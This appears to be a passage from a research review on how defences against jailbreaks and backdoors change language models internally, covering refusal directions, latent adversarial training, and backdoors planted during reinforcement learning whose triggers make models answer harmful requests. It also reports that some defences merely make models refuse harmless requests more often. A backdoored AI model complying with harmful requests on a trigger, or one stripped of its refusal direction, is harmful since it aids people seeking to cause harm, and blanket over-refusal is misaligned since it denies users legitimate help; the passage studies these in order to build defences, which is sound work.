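The classifier gives most of the protection without altering the harmful computation. Both defences respond to harm as it appears in the answer, and this may matter more than disrupting a particular route to it. The classifier faced an easier test, however, because no attacker tried to fool it.

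A defence can even change a model in the opposite way to what researchers expected. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, expected an earlier form of latent adversarial training to spread refusal over more directions in Llama 2 7B. Instead, refusal became more concentrated. After this training, the top two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between the model's states on harmful and harmless instructions, compared with 54% in the original model.

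In one study, after each model's own refusal direction was removed, the trained model refused 16.9% of harmful requests and the original refused 20.4%. That difference is within the margin of error, but the training clearly had not made refusal harder to remove. Coalson and Hong found the opposite with a later, targeted version of the training. With the refusal direction removed, their trained Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers only 7% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the original. The two studies also measured different things, since the first counted refusals and the second counted harmful answers, and an answer that does not refuse may still be harmless. Both versions of the training have the same name, so knowing the name is not enough to tell what either one does inside the model.

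Many defences may work just by making a model more cautious. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) examined how defences change the probability of refusal in LLaVA-1.5 13B, a model that takes images and text. Safety reminders in the prompt and further training mostly made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. Rewriting the user's query widened the gap between the two refusal rates. Both kinds of change can lower attack success, but only a wider gap shows the model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

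Researchers could test a defence more convincingly by undoing the specific change it is supposed to make. For *HARC*, they could remove the harm signal at the end of the request and see whether the trained model still refuses persona prompts. If it does, a stronger link from that signal cannot be what protects it. For fail-closed training, they could weaken the active directions by exactly as much as each attack does and check whether the remaining signals still produce a refusal.

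### Backdoors whose trigger the trainer does not know

Developers can train a model against a jailbreak by using examples of it. But a developer who suspects a backdoor and doesn't know the trigger can't make the model produce the behaviour on demand. Ordinary safety training may then reinforce what the model already does, which is to refuse only when the trigger is absent. This helps to explain how backdoors can survive safety training.

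Some of the predictions for jailbreaks apply to backdoors better than others. Extra refusal signals might survive a trigger that weakens one particular direction, but training without the trigger doesn't show whether they do. A stronger link between detecting harm and refusing could also help, unless the backdoor cuts that link or has its own route to the output. Intervening on the computation that produces the harmful answer looks more promising, because the trainer needs to know what that answer looks like but not what triggers it.

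Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors during reinforcement learning. Each trigger made the model give helpful answers to harmful requests. The researchers did not use the triggers or the models' own triggered answers in training, only a separate collection of harmful text. They compared ordinary DPO with DPO plus latent adversarial training, and scored the answers with a reward model that gives safer answers higher values. These are the average scores with the trigger present, for the four backdoors with complete figures:

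| Backdoor | Before training | DPO | DPO with latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

DPO alone left every score negative and strengthened the fifth backdoor. Adding approximate versions of the triggers to DPO helped in some cases but did not solve the problem. Adding latent adversarial training greatly improved the scores, probably because its search for harmful internal states reached some of the same states as the trigger. The researchers did not check this, so the training might instead have made refusal stronger in general.

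The description of the method as a solution to the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents* is too strong, because the trainer already knew that the hidden behaviour was answering harmful requests. A trainer who does not know whether a trigger causes insecure code, false information or harmful answers has no clear target for the search.

Other methods start from a known trigger. Kim and colleagues' weight edits require the defender to add the trigger to any prompt and observe what happens, so they don't directly help against an unknown trigger. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) instead uses known backdoors to remove unknown ones, and reports average attack success of 2.9% to 5.9% afterwards in three models. This could work if different triggers share components, as Mahmoud and colleagues' steering results partly suggest, but it may not work for a trigger with its own route. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*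 (2026) tests this idea more directly by planting eight backdoors in the same model and training it to ignore one. As a control, it also trains models on the same kind of text without triggers, since a backdoor can fade through ordinary forgetting.

Having a separate model check the finished answer avoids the need to find the backdoor's trigger. The backdoor cannot affect that model, but it might have shaped the internal states that a probe reads. However, the separate model can catch only harm that is visible in the text. It could stop an answer that explains how to hurt someone but miss a subtle security flaw in a long piece of code.
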